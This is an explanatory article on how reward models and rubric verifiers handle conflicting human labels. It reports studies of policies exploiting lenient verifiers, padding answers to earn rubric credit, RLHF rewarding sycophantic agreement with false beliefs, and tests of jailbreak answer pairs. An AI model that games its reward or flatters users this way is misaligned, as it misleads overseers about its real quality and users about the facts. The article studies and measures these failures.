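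In this example, A beats each alternative head to head, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists not choosing such a winner as a known failure of the Borda count. B is still defensible, because nobody ranks it last and 40% of labellers rank A last. But the developers never chose this rule, and whether it favours A or B depends on how the data was sampled.

The Borda count also gives labellers a reason to lie. If the 60% who prefer A claimed to like C better than B, the totals would be 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, and A would win. A developer could avoid the Borda count by training a model to predict each pairwise probability and then applying a different voting rule. Pairwise majority would pick A here. But majority preferences can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and no set of scores can reproduce that.

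Real reward models don't meet all the conditions of the theorem. Many data sets have only two answers per prompt, and a neural network applies what it learns from one prompt to others instead of scoring each answer independently. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the result on an artificial problem in which the options were numbers between 0 and 1. An option a below 0.8 was worth a to everyone. From 0.8 upwards, it was worth 2a to half the population and nothing to the other half, so its average value was still a. The option 0.81 is therefore slightly better on average than 0.79, but its Borda count is 0.46, while that of 0.79 is 0.89. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count rather than the averages.

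They also trained reward models on HH-RLHF, whose labellers judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They tested the models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into answering a harmful request. The reward model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of pairs. That figure was 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both, whose training data did not mark which standard each label reflected. They measured only how the reward models ranked answers and did not train a policy with those models.

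### How conflict encourages shortcuts

Siththaranjan and colleagues had to alter the HH-RLHF data to get this conflict. In the original data, most helpfulness comparisons involve innocent prompts and most harmlessness comparisons involve prompts written to provoke harm, so the reward models learned to score answers by whichever standard the prompt indicated. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. The 25.1% figure thus describes a deliberately severe conflict in which some of the labels came from GPT-3.5. The result on the original data also shows that a reward model will use anything in the text that predicts the label. The prompt was a sensible cue in this case, but a model could also learn to use a cue that has nothing to do with the quality of the answer.

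Suppose a data set contains borderline requests, each with one answer that complies and one that refuses. One of the two, chosen at random, uses bullet points. Half the labellers favour complying and half favour refusing. They choose the answer they favour 95% of the time when it has the bullet points, and 85% of the time when the other answer has them.

Once the labels are pooled, complying wins half the comparisons and adds nothing to the score. The answer with bullet points wins 55%, the average of 95% and 15%, so bullet points add log(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 points. They are the only feature the policy can use to raise its score, even though they had only a small effect on each labeller. If the data recorded each labeller's standard, a model could fit the same choices with 2.34 points for meeting the standard and 0.60 for bullet points, so formatting would still count but could never outweigh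 the content.

There is little direct evidence that this happens in practice. In an appendix, *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that when the team mixed pairs with opposite preferences in early experiments, reward models tended to learn spurious correlations such as text format. Writing down in advance what each comparison was meant to reward helped to avoid this. The paper gives no figures for either observation, and the team left both out of the main results because it had not studied them enough. They are best treated as practical hints from a team that had handled a great many preference pairs.

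The paper's benchmark results are consistent with the idea. RM-Bench includes hard cases in which the worse answer has the more attractive style. The new 8-billion-parameter reward model ranked 86.5% of these cases correctly, compared with 49.3% for its predecessor of the same size. But the new training data was also larger and more accurate, so we can't credit the improvement to removing conflicts alone.

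### Soft labels

The simplest way to respect disagreement is to keep the proportions. Many data sets reduce several labels to the majority's choice. A soft label instead records the share of labellers who preferred each answer, and the loss weights the two outcomes accordingly:

```
loss = −0.6 × log P(A preferred)  −  0.4 × log P(B preferred)
```

With soft labels, the best fit for a 60/40 split is again a reward gap of 0.405. Training on each vote separately would give the same result, so soft labels are an improvement only over majority labels. With a majority label, a 60/40 split looks the same as 100/0, and the loss keeps falling however large the gap becomes.

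*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared soft labels with majority labels on data sets with several labels per pair. After training on MultiPref, the soft-label model was less accurate than the majority-label model on RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models (71.7% against 75.9%), but more accurate on human votes from the website Chatbot Arena (59.3% against 57.1%). After training on HelpSteer3, a larger successor to HelpSteer2, the soft-label model did better on both tests. Soft labels had the clearest advantage when the researchers used the MultiPref models to train a policy. Gold scores soon fell with the majority-label model, even though the two models had performed about equally well in best-of-n sampling.

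A soft label preserves the fact that 60% of labellers chose answer A and 40% chose B, but the reward model can represent this split only by moving the two scores closer together, as it would for two answers of nearly equal quality. Soft labels also don't record how much is at stake for each group, so the label would be the same even if the 40% who chose B stood to lose ten times as much as the others gained.

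### Filtering out disputed pairs

A developer can also try to train only on comparisons with a clear answer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* did this, starting from 40 million public preference pairs and keeping 26 million. In the first stage, language models tagged each pair with its topic, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a good answer should contain. The models rated 6.2% of pairs as highly controversial and another 20% as moderately so. Human annotators then checked pairs against these tags, using search engines and other tools. They prioritized objective questions and discarded any pair they could not decide.

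The second stage was automatic. The team trained a reward model on the human-checked pairs alone. They then kept further pairs if the original label agreed with this model and with at least one other judge, either a group of language models or the best reward model so far. For one version, the team also trained on rejected pairs with their labels reversed.

Curation substantially improved the reward models' scores. In a trial with an early version of the data, they averaged 72.2 points across benchmarks after eight rounds of adding uncurated pairs, 79.0 with filtered pairs, and 83.0 when the team also added pairs with reversed labels. The average was only 74.2 when language models and a reward model filtered the pairs without human guidance. People who checked a sample of the second stage's decisions agreed with 86% of its decisions to keep a label and 92% of its decisions to reverse one.

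It is unclear how much of the gain came from removing conflicting labels, because the same process also removed plain mistakes. The benchmarks also show the benefits of filtering better than its costs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* itself suggests that clear training preferences may help because the benchmark pairs have clear answers too. A reward model that had lost a minority's view would not necessarily score lower on these benchmarks.

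A filter of this kind cannot tell a dissenting label from an error. If the model trained on checked pairs ranks A above B, the filter may drop or reverse the labels of the 40% who chose B. The remaining data would then make a divided population look unanimous. The paper acknowledges that its procedure may miss minority preferences and that not all the discarded pairs were wrong. Filtering also doesn't keep disputed questions out of later training. The policy will still answer them, and the reward model will score those answers based on what it learned from other questions.

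### Rewards that predict a distribution

A reward model can instead output a distribution over possible scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues built two versions. One gives each answer a mean and a variance, and the other gives a probability for each of ten evenly spaced scores. For two answers, A and B, both versions take the probability that A is preferred to be the probability that a random draw from A's distribution exceeds a random draw from B's. Training makes the observed choices as likely as possible.

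On HH-RLHF, these models' scores revealed the pooling, even though the models had no information about which standard each labeller had used. The researchers calculated the share of variation in scores that came from differences between answers rather than from the spread within each answer's distribution. For the mean-and-variance model, the share was 0.89 on helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 on harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 on the combined data.

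The two models that predicted distributions ranked answers more safely than the ordinary pooled model only when they used the bottom 1% of each answer's distribution, which penalises answers with a wide spread. When they ranked answers by average score, they preferred the jailbroken answer 30.5% and 32.1% of the time, compared with 25.1% for the ordinary model. Using the bottom 1% cut their rates to 20.3% and 13.4%. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was about 66%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

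This caution works well when most people gain 0.1 from A and the rest lose a full point, because a low percentile reflects the large loss and correctly favours B. But if information about the Pell Grant helps 20% of users a great deal and slightly annoys the other 80%, the bottom of the distribution contains only annoyed users, and the cautious ranking leaves the grant out, as the majority would.

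*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses the probabilities a language model assigns to each step on a rating scale. For a pair of answers, it multiplies the two sets of probabilities into a grid and adds up the cells where the chosen answer has the higher rating. The Bradley-Terry model is a special case with a continuous scale and a fixed distribution shape. A further method uses labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to push an answer's probability into the matching part of the scale, so that ratings reflect quality as well as rank.

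The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2 on four benchmarks, compared with 69.9 for DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a model that writes a critique before scoring. Adding the quality labels lowered the average slightly, to 73.9. Without RewardBench, which the researchers consider contaminated by training data, adding the labels raised the average slightly, from 68.5 to 68.9.

The paper also argues that its distributions can have two peaks and so represent two camps of labellers. But a model that can represent two camps will not necessarily find them, and accuracy on these benchmarks does not test whether it does. Suppose answer A always scores 5, while answer B scores 4 with probability 0.6 and 6 with probability 0.4. A then wins 60% of the time. It wins just as often if B always scores 5 and A scores 6 with probability 0.6 and 4 with probability 0.4. Both solutions fit the comparison of A and B equally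 well, although B is the controversial answer in the first and A is in the second.

### Why comparisons do not fix both the mean and the spread

The ambiguity is easiest to see when each answer's score follows a normal distribution, with mean r and standard deviation s. The predicted chance that A wins is

```
P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )
```

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. A 60/40 split means that the fraction inside the brackets equals 0.253. The means could be 0.253 apart with a combined spread of 1, which describes two similar answers. They could also be 2.53 apart with a combined spread of 10, which describes answers that differ greatly on average but divide people even more.

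Comparisons with other answers to the same prompt can show which answers have relatively wide spreads. Some ambiguity remains because, as Fang and colleagues show, multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all the predictions unchanged. The multiplier could even differ between prompts, since labellers only compare answers to the same prompt. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model avoids this problem by fixing the amount of noise in advance.

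The scale of the scores matters more for some uses than for others. If best-of-n sampling picks the answer to a prompt with the best bottom 1% of scores, it will pick the same answer after all the means and spreads are multiplied by 10. But a larger spread on one prompt than on another does not show that people disagree more about the first. In reinforcement learning, larger scores also weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward.

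Fang and colleagues resolve the ambiguity with two extra yes-or-no labels for each answer, which they call anchors. The labels record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. If the probabilities of passing are q₁ and q₂, and z₁ and z₂ are the corresponding points on the standard normal curve, then

```
s = (high threshold − low threshold) / (z₁ − z₂)
r = low threshold + s × z₁
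```

With thresholds of −1 and 1, an answer that passes the low one 84% of the time and the high one 16% of the time has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. An answer that passes them 60% and 40% of the time also has a mean of 0, but a standard deviation of almost 4. Each would win half the time in a direct comparison, so that comparison alone would not reveal the difference in standard deviation.

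The anchored models mostly beat those trained on comparisons alone. With anchors from a DeepSeek language model and HelpSteer3 comparisons, accuracy on RewardBench was 83.8%, against 79.4% for soft-label Bradley-Terry and 78.7% for the normal model without anchors. The same kind of anchored model trained on MultiPref scored 80.4% on RewardBench, but on Chatbot Arena votes it scored 58.2%, slightly below soft-label Bradley-Terry at 59.3%. In policy training, gold scores stayed steady with anchored models but soon declined with the normal model without anchors.

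The anchors came from another reward model or from language models acting as judges, not from the original labellers. The baselines had no access to the judges' knowledge of answer quality, which may account for part of the improvement. To estimate how divided people are, q₁ should also be the share of people who think the answer passes. Here each answer gets one verdict based on one judge's score, so the estimated spread partly reflects how hard that verdict is to predict from the text. Asking several people whether each answer is acceptable, as Chua and colleagues did in Malaysia, would come closer to measuring human disagreement.

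Even with perfect anchors, a normal distribution would not show who holds which view. Because it has a single peak, it describes a population of uncertain people in the same way as one split into two opposed camps.

### Separate rewards for groups

If the developers know why labels conflict, they can train a separate reward for each group of labellers or each standard. Fang and colleagues mention methods that do this using demographic details, group membership or information about individual users. In the HH-RLHF experiment, models trained on a single standard did better on that standard than the pooled model. The harmlessness-only model preferred the jailbroken answer 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for the pooled model, and the helpfulness-only model predicted helpfulness labels with 72.6% accuracy, compared with 68.2%. But neither single-standard model could do both jobs. The harmlessness-only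 model, for example, predicted helpfulness labels with only 49.5% accuracy, no better than chance.

Training a separate reward model for each group or standard requires a record of which one each label reflects. HH-RLHF has this record because labellers were asked about helpfulness and harmlessness separately. There is no such record when labellers interpret the same instruction differently without saying so, and grouping them by age or country would help only if their interpretations correlated with age or country. Labellers within a group can also disagree, and the group's reward model will average over their opinions just as a pooled model does.

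Even with a separate reward model for each group, somebody must still decide how to combine the rewards when one answer has to serve everyone. Suppose 60% of people gain 0.1 from answer A and the other 40% lose a full point. If everyone in the first group chooses A and everyone in the second rejects it, each group's model learns a large gap in favour of that group's answer, and neither gap shows which group has more to lose.

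## Do written rubrics make the reward consistent?

A developer can write a rubric for each prompt and give every criterion a weight, instead of training a reward model on people's choices. A verifier, usually a general-purpose language model, checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the sum of their weights. The rubric's author decides whether "helpful" means informative or supportive, so that choice is no longer left to labellers.

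Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from the data company Scale AI, compute the reward as

```
reward = (   sum of w   over desired criteria that the answer meets
           + sum of |w| over undesired criteria that it avoids )
         / sum of |w| over all criteria
```

The weight w is positive for desired qualities and negative for undesired ones, and the reward lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a user asks whether antibiotics will cure a cold, and the policy replies, "No. Viruses cause colds, so antibiotics won't help." Two verifiers grade this answer on a four-item rubric.

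| Criterion | Weight | Lenient verifier | Strict verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that antibiotics do not cure a cold | 4 | met: 4 | met: 4 |
| Explains that viruses cause colds and that antibiotics act only on bacteria | 3 | met: 3 | not met: 0 |
| Explains when to see a doctor | 1 | not met: 0 | not met: 0 |
| Suggests an antibiotic or a dose | −2 | avoided: 2 | avoided: 2 |
| **Reward** | | 9/10 = 0.9 | 6/10 = 0.6 |

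The answer never mentions bacteria, though a reader could infer from it that antibiotics don't act on viruses. The lenient verifier gives credit for this inference, and the strict one doesn't.

This one verdict can change what the policy learns. Mahmoud and colleagues train with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose the group's only other answer is "No, antibiotics don't work on colds. See a doctor if you're still ill after ten days." Both verifiers give it 0.7. Training with the lenient verifier then makes the answer about viruses more likely, and training with the strict one makes it less likely.

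Instructions can settle some of these cases. Under the grading prompt in the Scale AI study, the verifier should reject a compound criterion unless the answer meets every part. The exception is a list that follows words like "such as" or "including", where one example is enough. The strict verifier is right about the cold answer under this rule, but verifiers don't always follow it.

### How often verifiers agree

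Mahmoud and colleagues had several models grade answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. They compared each verdict with the majority verdict of a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. Agreement with the panel varied much more among the candidates for use in training. In the table, "wrongly credited" means the share of all verdicts in which the verifier accepted a criterion that the panel's majority rejected.

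| Verifier | Medicine: agreement | Medicine: wrongly credited | Science: agreement | Science: wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

GPT-OSS-120B's 92% agreement with the panel is well above the 60% to 80% at which people usually agree about preferences, but many of the verdicts are easy. If the panel accepts 30% of criteria, which is roughly the untrained policy's score from the panel in science, a verifier that rejects everything will agree with it 70% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement and makes the difference between verifiers clearer. At that 30% rate, GPT-OSS-120B would have a kappa of about 0.82 in science and GPT-4o-mini about 0.50.

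Rubrics in this study average about 26 criteria. At 92% agreement, about two verdicts per answer conflict with the panel's, and at 76% about six do. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel in the total score, but in science GPT-4o-mini wrongly gives credit for 19.8% of criteria and wrongly denies credit for only 4.4%. That would raise an equally weighted score by about 15 points out of 100.

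Conflicting labels don't always change which answer is preferred. For *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026), four language models labelled 2,400 answers to questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. The labels recorded whether an answer attempted the question or abstained, whether the supplied passages supported it, and whether it was correct and complete. The researchers turned the labels into preferences by comparing two answers on these points in order and stopping at the first difference. If the passages didn't contain the information needed, only abstaining counted.

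When they rebuilt the preferences from the judges' independent labels, 91.7% kept the direction given by the main judge's labels and only 1.2% reversed. Most of the rest presumably became ties. The rule helps explain this stability, because a dispute about whether the passages support an answer has no effect if one answer abstained and the other did not. In a weighted sum, by contrast, every verdict moves the score. The judges' agreement doesn't establish that they were right, and the paper leaves validation by legal experts to future work.

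### Training against a weak and a strong verifier

A verifier's random mistakes add noise to the reward. Repeated mistakes are worse because the policy can learn to produce the answers that trigger them. To measure this, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on medical or science prompts with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier. A three-member panel that took no part in training graded the same answers on the same rubrics. Its score, the reference reward, counted a criterion as met only if all three members accepted it.

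Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training verifier now accepted but had rejected at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

```
exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three
                    panel members reject
                    / weight of all newly credited criteria
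```

If the verifier newly accepts criteria worth 20 points and all three panel members reject criteria worth 13 of those points, the rate is 65%. Requiring all three to reject a criterion makes this a cautious estimate, provided they don't make the same mistakes.

With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When the researchers repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini on larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

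The rate can rise even if the policy isn't finding more errors, as long as genuine improvements become rarer while the number of wrong credits stays the same. The scores show that genuine improvements did stop. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the reference reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training reward kept rising.

HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, gave a similar result with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. It lost about a fifth of its gain, though the paper reports a quarter. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316.

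All of these judges are language models. To check the panel against people, the researchers used pass or fail labels that medical and science experts gave to a separate set of answers. They report macro-F1, which averages how well a grader identifies passes and how well it identifies fails, with 100 as a perfect score. Panel members scored between 79 and 81, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 and GPT-4o-mini scored about 75. A fairly small difference on fixed answers went with a very large difference in training. The researchers trained each configuration only once, so the study doesn't show how much the results would vary between runs.

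### What the verifiers get wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues had language models classify all 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs.

- **Partly met criteria (36.0%).** The verifier credited a compound criterion when the answer met only part of it, despite the instruction to require every part.
- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The verifier credited a claim that the answer only implied, or one that lacked a required reason or qualification.
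- **Imprecise matches (29.4%).** The verifier accepted a related concept, or merely the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. This suggests that the errors come from the task of checking criteria rather than a quirk of one model.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested whether a judge's verdict depends on the required content. The researchers took 1,000 answers from training that a judge had credited with meeting a criterion, and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it while leaving general remarks in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When the researchers instead deleted the general remarks and kept the required content, the judges retained 93.1% and 95.0% of the credits, respectively. The required content therefore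 made some difference, but most credits did not depend on it. The exact percentages assume that GPT-5.5 deleted all the relevant content.

In one of their examples, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met. Asking the question would not have raised the score on this criterion, so training would not favour asking.

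### Detecting the problem without a panel

Three frontier models are expensive to run on every criterion, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper check, the *self-internalisation gap*. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten answers to each question. They then compare how probable the same policy makes those answers with and without the rubric in its prompt:

```
gap = average over the sampled answers of
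      ( log-probability per token without the rubric
        − log-probability per token with the rubric )
```

A token is a word or part of a word. If the average log-probability is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.1 without it, the gap is −0.2. A gap closer to zero means the policy now writes without the rubric much as it would with it.

In all four runs the gap closely followed the reference reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the gap stopped closing around when the reference reward peaked, while the problem was not visible in the training reward. The practical benefit was small, however. For three policy sizes in the medical setting, stopping where the gap was closest to zero would have lost at most 0.13% of the best reference reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the peak of the training reward.

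The check works because the policy can follow a rubric it is shown. Even before training, the model scored 0.75 on the medical prompts when shown the rubric, about twice what any policy trained with GPT-4o-mini scored without it. But the gap is measured against answers written to the rubric, so it can't detect anything the rubric leaves out.

### When the rubric leaves something out

A verifier can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a bad answer. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The rubric about colds has the same weakness. An answer that meets all three desired criteria and suggests no antibiotic scores 1.0 with either verifier, even if it adds that vitamin C cures a cold within a day.

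To separate rubric omissions from verifier errors, Mahmoud and colleagues had three frontier models compare answers from the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B and the original model, both with and without the rubric. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it. Both methods gave a clear majority verdict on 432 prompts, and on 304 of these the judges favoured the trained policy with the rubric and the original model without it. Verifier error alone is unlikely to explain this reversal, since strong judges were applying the rubric.

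In ratings made without the rubric, on a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. A stronger training verifier reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. In science, the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B came closest to matching its starting point, but still won only 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric.

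Calling these judges "rubric-free" is slightly misleading, because their prompt also contained written standards. They had to score completeness, correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety separately, and rank a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. These instructions directly penalised faults that the training rubrics mostly ignored. No doctors took part in the comparison, so it is clearer evidence of a conflict between two written standards than of a loss of medical quality.

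The training rubrics did not account for those faults because they mostly rewarded answers for what they included. The researchers had a language model classify 12,956 criteria. *Presence-based* criteria, which an answer meets by including a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, carried 90.2% of the weight. *Absence-based* criteria, which require an answer to be free of errors or other undesirable content, carried 8.6%. This imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric writer can list ten facts that belong in an answer about colds, but not every possible false claim about them.

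During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and ordinary reward models also tend to favour longer answers. For a given prompt, answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher proportion of them. The policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims.

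The paper acknowledges that this evidence is correlational. HealthBench gives absence-based criteria 22.5% of the weight, and on its prompts the judges with and without rubrics split in the same direction only 33% of the time, compared with 70% on the study's own prompts. That fits the explanation, but the different prompts could also have caused the gap. A direct test would retrain the policy with more weight on absence-based criteria.

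### Changing which criteria count

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the rubric unchanged but removes a random share of its criteria from the reward at each training step. The reward scores every answer to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores are comparable. An opening summary that satisfies "well-organised" on every prompt then earns credit only when that criterion remains.

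The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a gold judge on separate test questions. With every rubric criterion kept, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. Dropping about half the criteria raised the average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. This slowed the decline but did not stop it, as the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when no criteria were dropped. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria gave a slightly worse result than dropping none.

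Dropout is less effective when several criteria require the same thing. If each of two near-duplicates has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. *Block Dropout*, a variant in the same paper, groups criteria with similar wording and removes each group as a whole, which raises the figure to 50%. The grouping can miss duplicates, though. In a rubric on nursemaid's elbow, a childhood injury, two criteria that both require the peak age of 2 to 3 years fall into different groups.

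Almost every result comes from a single run, and in the one exception, the 4-billion-parameter medical model, scores varied enough between runs to warrant caution. One run with ordinary dropout scored 26.2%, three points above training without dropout, but a second scored 23.1%, just below that baseline. Two runs with Block Dropout scored 25.9% and 25.1%. Dropout also can't add a missing criterion or, on average, change the relative influence of the existing ones, including any that the verifier applies incorrectly.

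### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* checks a rubric for omissions and vague wording before any policy trains on it. A language model writes an answer meant to pass every criterion but fail the task. If the verifier gives the answer full marks and a separate judge confirms a serious defect, another model revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the revision preserves the other valid criteria. The process runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three without an accepted revision.

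In the Paris example, the revised rubric adds the missing factual check. But the average number of criteria on one benchmark rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so most of the improvement must come from changes to existing criteria. Across nine sets of answer pairs, the revised rubrics ranked the better answer higher 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the initial rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. When the attacker only described possible defects, without writing an answer that contained them, the figure fell to 71.7%.

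The revised rubrics also led to better policies, giving the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure. Some of those measures control for length and formatting, so longer answers alone probably don't explain the gains. The researchers call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking, since they did not track a training score alongside a gold score during training. One language model also serves as attacker, judge, repairer and reviewer, so a defect it can't detect is likely to survive all seven rounds.

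### Requiring evidence for each verdict

MetaRubric changes how the verifier scores a criterion. The judge gives separate scores between 0 and 1 for whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether the available evidence supports it. The criterion receives the lowest of the three:

```
criterion score = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)
```

Suppose a judge gives the stent answer 0.9 for satisfaction but 0.1 for coverage because the answer never asks where the patient lives. The criterion then scores 0.1. The method also rewards answers from which a small language model can work out the relevant facts. Between training stages, it gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy often fails, and it rewrites ambiguous criteria. A rewrite must improve agreement with reference judges without changing what the criterion requires.

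On PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research abstracts, MetaRubric was 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points more accurate than GRPO with a fixed judge, but only 0.2 to 1.8 points more accurate than the best of three other reinforcement learning algorithms. Removing the coverage and support checks lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's score on the hard part of HealthBench by 1.22 points, and keeping the rubric's wording and weights fixed lowered it by 3.17.

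The final rubric did not work well on its own. When Fan and Yoon used it to retrain the 4-billion-parameter model from the start, the model scored 9.04 on the same test, compared with 13.02 for the full method and 10.56 for ordinary GRPO. The benefit may come from adjusting the rubric to the policy's current mistakes rather than from better wording that developers could reuse. They ran each configuration only once, so chance may explain some of these differences.

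### How much still depends on the author and the verifier

Rubrics remove one source of inconsistency because every answer to a prompt is judged by the same written criteria, whereas two labellers may apply different standards without saying so. But someone still has to choose the criteria and their weights. If the four criteria about colds had equal weight, the lenient verifier would give both correct answers 0.75, yet a developer who cared most about patients seeing a doctor could reasonably rank the second one higher. Whoever sets the weights decides which ranking is used, and the scores don't show that anyone disagreed.

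Better wording also removes only part of the variation between verifiers. In the RubricArmor experiments, five other verifiers graded the same answer pairs. On JudgeBench, a set of pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, accuracy across verifiers ranged from 63.4% to 73.2% with the initial rubrics and from 71.5% to 79.9% with the revised ones. Every verifier improved, but the gap between the best and worst shrank only from 9.8 points to 8.5.

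## Which presentation cues do reward models reward, and how do they reach the policy?

A labeller who chooses between two answers also chooses between their lengths, layouts and tones. The reward model learns to reward whichever of these help predict the choice. Such cues are easy to detect and partly informative, since a thorough answer is usually longer than a careless one, and people who know a subject tend to use its vocabulary. A reward model that gives some credit for length will therefore predict labels better than one that ignores it, as long as the longer answers it scores tend to be more thorough. Training the policy can make answers longer without making them more thorough, because padding an answer raises its score and requires no further knowledge.

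Length is the oldest example here. Stiennon and colleagues noticed in 2020 that their reward model favoured longer summaries. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) credits Singhal and colleagues (2024) with the broader finding that reward models often score long answers highly whether or not the answers are helpful.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for several cues in the training data for a widely used family of reward models. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer had a list, labellers chose it 65.5% of the time. The equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4%. With no other information about the answers, a Bradley-Terry model would give a list log(0.655/0.345) = 0.64 points and jargon 0.18.

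A cue can correlate with a label in the training data without the trained model using it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested for this in text classifiers that decide whether one sentence contradicts another. In their training data, the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" at an odds ratio of 2.86. *UNMASK* removed such cues with small edits that kept the meaning, then checked whether the prediction changed. The edits confirmed that one classifier relied on nine of ten candidate cues, while a second, trained on the same data, relied on only six. The same search found surface cues in RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, but *UNMASK* did not check whether any reward model uses them.

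### Cues that labellers like and cues that they don't

A reward model can favour flattery for two different reasons. Labellers may enjoy flattery, in which case the model has predicted them correctly and the labels themselves depart from what the designers want. Or labellers may be indifferent to it, and the model rewards it because the flattering answers in its training data happened to be better in other ways. More labels from the same people can correct only the second mistake. (Conflicting labels can also push a model towards such shortcuts, as the bullet-point example showed.)

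In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when labellers' preferences lead to a reward for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the labels, the average score gap across all pairs of an agreeing and a correcting answer equals the average log-odds of labellers choosing the agreeing one.

This average can have the opposite sign to the majority of choices. Suppose labellers choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time against nine corrections out of ten, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is exceptionally clear:

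```
0.9 × log(0.60/0.40)  +  0.1 × log(0.01/0.99)  =  0.365 − 0.460  =  −0.095
```

The agreeing answer wins 54% of all comparisons, yet corrections score slightly higher on average. A few decisive rejections can outweigh many mild preferences.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that labellers might lean towards agreement because they find a supportive answer kinder or because they share the user's misconception. The second reason leads to a conjecture, which the paper does not test, that rewards should favour sycophantic answers more strongly when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers.

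Some reward models also respond to cues that labellers have no obvious reason to care about, such as the order in which a question lists its possible answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them recent and strong and one older. On school maths problems that listed the possible answers in a sentence, the older model's accuracy differed by 37 percentage points depending on whether the correct answer came first or last. For the recent Skywork-Llama-8B, the difference was 24 points. The models probably picked up this sensitivity from something other than labellers' preferences.

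### Changing the cue and keeping the content

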